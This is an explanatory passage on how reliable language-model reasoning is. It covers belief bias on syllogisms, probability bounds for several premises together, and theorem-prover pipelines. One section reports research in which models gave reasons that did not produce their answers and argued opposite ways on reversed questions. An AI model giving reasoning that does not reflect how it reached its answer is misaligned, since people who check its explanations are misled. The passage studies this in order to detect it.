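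Poddar and colleagues retested the effect on 14 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. The models judged 160 syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". Their accuracy was 10.8 points higher on average when a syllogism's validity matched the believability of its conclusion than when the two conflicted. The effect was nearly absent in the best models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100% when the two matched and 99.2% when they conflicted. Llama 3.3 70B scored 85.3% and 53.6%.

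On this measure, a tendency to answer "incorrect" can look like an effect of belief. Half of the syllogisms used made-up words such as "blargs", and the researchers counted their conclusions as unbelievable. A model that always answered "incorrect" would therefore score 78% when logic and belief agreed and 26% when they conflicted, a gap of 52 points, even though belief had no effect on its answers. The same tendency seems to explain the 28-point gap for Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model. It accepted only 42.8% of the valid arguments. The published figures imply that it accepted about 38% of those with believable conclusions and 44% of the others, whereas a belief effect would make it accept more of the believable ones.

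A second retest used data from a 2026 competition in which half of the arguments are valid and half of the conclusions are plausible, with every combination of the two included. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026), a small reasoning model, Qwen3 4B Thinking, judged 500 of these syllogisms and got 84.2% right. Its "content effect" was 14.7 points. This is the average of two gaps in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible conclusions and one between valid and invalid arguments.

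Even an unbiased model should show a content effect of nearly 4 points by chance at this accuracy, according to a formula from Kartáč and colleagues, if the four groups are of equal size. The observed effect is far larger, but some of it could again come from a lean towards one verdict, which the second gap would pick up. So the strongest models seem to no longer show the belief effect on three-line arguments, but smaller reasoning models may still show it. Neither test covers long documents, where a model has more opportunity to fill in missing information from its prior beliefs.

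### The same answer to opposite questions

A model may also write reasons that did not produce its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for this with reversed questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" They removed pairs where the same answer could be correct for both questions, leaving 4,834. Fifteen models answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step before each "yes" or "no".

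Gemini 2.5 Flash had to decide whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered "no". When asked whether the Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River, it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents, and again answered "no". Over 200 runs of each question, it answered "no" to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. Each argument looks plausible on its own.

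The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if the accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 points and the error matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that kind of question. The rates varied widely:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.04 |

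The lowest rates are too small to be informative. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the data is still ambiguous, and when they collected 100 responses per question from the eight models with the lowest rates, only 76% of the flagged pairs still met the criteria. The high rates are harder to dismiss. Letting models answer "N/A" reduced the problem slightly for most of them but didn't remove it, so the forced choice isn't the main cause.

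The word order might instead affect which facts a model recalls. In about half of the flagged pairs, the only visible change was in the facts, such as two different release dates for the same film. The model may have picked a date to suit its answer, or it may have recalled the wrong date and based its answer on that. But in about 18% of the flagged pairs, the model cited the same facts both times and changed only the argument, which poor recall can't explain. A model's internal state before it began to reason also partly reflected the lean.

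A convincing `reasoning` field is weak evidence that the reasoning led to the value in the `answer` field. Even when the reasoning comes first, the answer may not depend on it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a way to test this by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and having the model answer immediately. If the answer after the first sentence already matches the final one, the remaining sentences probably didn't determine it.

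A model could pass such tests by answering both reversed questions correctly and still give reasons that played no part in its answers. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore recommend using written reasoning to find grounds for distrusting an answer, and advise against using it to certify one. An invalid step is a good reason to check the answer, whether or not that step caused it.

### Combining small judgements outside the model

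A developer can ask the model only small yes/no questions and have software combine the answers, which avoids relying on the model's argument. The final answer then results from the recorded steps, because the software carried them out. Each small answer is still a forced choice made for unknown reasons, but a person can check a small answer more easily than a long argument.

The optimiser of Junias and Pacheco, from the earlier comparison of readouts, works this way. For the option "a marker AND chalk", let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be its marks for the two items, 1 for true and 0 for false, and let $x$ be its mark for the whole option. It has to satisfy

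$$x\le y_1,\qquad x\le y_2,\qquad x\ge y_1+y_2-1$$

The first two rules make the option false if either item is false, and the third makes it true if both are true. Similar rules cover OR and NEITHER/NOR. The table compares this method's macro-F1 with the best result Llama 3.1 8B achieved when shown the complete options.

| Options | Commonsense, direct | Commonsense, combined | Reading, direct | Reading, combined |
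|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEITHER/NOR | 13.9 | 76.8 | 15.2 | 73.4 |
| All types | 48.3 | 77.0 | 47.6 | 75.6 |

The model could often tell that each of two items was wrong, but it couldn't reliably combine the two rejections, even when it reasoned step by step. A 70-billion-parameter model also scored below 29 on NEITHER/NOR options when it saw them whole. On AND options, which models already handle fairly well, the method did slightly better than direct prompting on one benchmark and slightly worse on the other.

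When every item is marked correctly, the optimiser always picks the right option, so every wrong choice starts with a misjudged item. Before calibration, the model judged 83.0% of the items in the commonsense set correctly, and 75.8% of the final choices were right. The optimiser also used the fact that exactly one of the four options was correct. Simpler ways of combining the same scores, which did not use this fact, did 2.5 to 3.6 points worse, often because they left no single valid option. A developer checking whether a report supports a claim usually has no such information.

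### How probable are several premises together?

A program that keeps the probabilities of the small judgements has to work out the probability that they are all correct. Suppose a conclusion needs three premises, and a model gives each a calibrated probability of 0.9. In 100 such cases, each premise is false in 10. All three are true in 90 cases if the false premises always occur together, but in only 70 if they never do. The probability that all three are true can therefore be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.729, which is right if the premises are independent but not in general.

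For $n$ premises with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the bounds are

$$\max\Bigl(0,\;1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\Bigr)\;\le\;P(\text{all true})\;\le\;\min(p_1,\dots,p_n)$$

With two premises, the lower bound is $p_1+p_2-1$, the same form as the third rule for AND above. The gap between the bounds widens quickly as premises are added. If ten premises each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all ten are true can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, and is about 0.35 if they are independent. To guarantee a probability of 0.95 that three equally probable premises are all true, each would need a probability of at least 0.983.

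One model's judgements about the same document are unlikely to be independent, because a single misreading can affect all of them. If errors tend to occur together, the true probability of the conjunction will be higher than the product of the separate probabilities, but a developer needs labelled cases to measure the difference. The program could also test coherence by asking the model about the conjunction directly and checking whether the answer falls within the bounds set by the separate probabilities.

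The conclusion of a valid argument is at least as probable as its premises together. If "every Leeds valve passed" and "valve 12 is from Leeds" each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that valve 12 passed is at least 0.8. It could be as high as 1, because valve 12 may have passed even if another Leeds valve failed or if valve 12 came from somewhere else. So if the premises are improbable, the argument gives weak support to its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true for other reasons.

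### Errors that survive a valid derivation

When the premises are in ordinary sentences, solver-based methods have the model translate them into logical formulas, and a theorem prover checks whether the conclusion follows. In Kartáč and colleagues' system, Qwen3 4B Thinking translates one sentence at a time, so "all roses are flowers" becomes $\forall x\,(\text{Rose}(x)\rightarrow\text{Flower}(x))$. Simple rules then convert the formulas into the syntax of the theorem prover Prover9, which searches for a proof.

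When the model wrote the formulas and the theorem prover Prover9 judged their validity, accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 84.2% when the model judged validity itself. The content effect fell from 14.7 points to 2.3, about what chance would produce. The improvement came from the prover, since the model got only 79.2% right when it judged its own formulas without Prover9. The format also mattered. When the model wrote Prover9's syntax directly, 18% of its formulas contained syntax errors and accuracy was 86.0%.

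Prover9 checks only the formulas it is given, so a mistranslation can make it reject a valid argument. In one example, the premises were that a computer is never a tablet and that all tablets are electronic devices, and the conclusion was that some electronic devices are not computers. The model translated "not computers" as a new property, `noncomputer`, instead of the negation of `computer`. The formulas didn't connect the two properties, so the conclusion no longer followed from the premises.

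Ambiguous sentences are harder to deal with. "It is not true that any flower is a plant" can mean that some flowers are not plants or that no flower is. If all roses are flowers and roses exist, the second meaning implies that some roses are not plants, but the first doesn't. If the writer meant the first and the model translates the second, the prover will produce a valid proof from a premise the writer didn't intend. The researchers found that only two of the system's 21 errors on the 500 syllogisms were clear mistranslations. Nine came from ambiguities like this one or from differences between systems of logic, and in the other ten the answer key was wrong.

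A correct translation can also contain a false premise. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a small medical database that deliberately included the false rule that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, are not addictive. From this rule and the fact that Valium is a benzodiazepine, the software validly derived that Valium is not addictive. "Sound" in the paper's title refers only to the rules of inference, so a conclusion drawn from a false premise can still be false.

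To catch such errors, Allen and colleagues asked GPT-4o separately whether it could verify each derived statement and whether it could refute it. The software derived 712 statements from the original 228 and flagged 92 conflicts, including the one about Valium. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the software uses a logic that confines each contradiction to the statements involved.

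The check can itself be wrong. On two sets of factual questions, leading models answered that they could both verify and refute about 30% of the statements. About 59% remained after removing these and those they could neither verify nor refute. Macro-F1 on the remaining statements was 0.70 and 0.74 for the two sets, compared with 0.63 and 0.66 when the models had to judge every statement, with one question per statement. Some of the gain must come from leaving out harder cases. The software will also find no conflict if the model that checks the conclusion makes the same error that produced the false premise.
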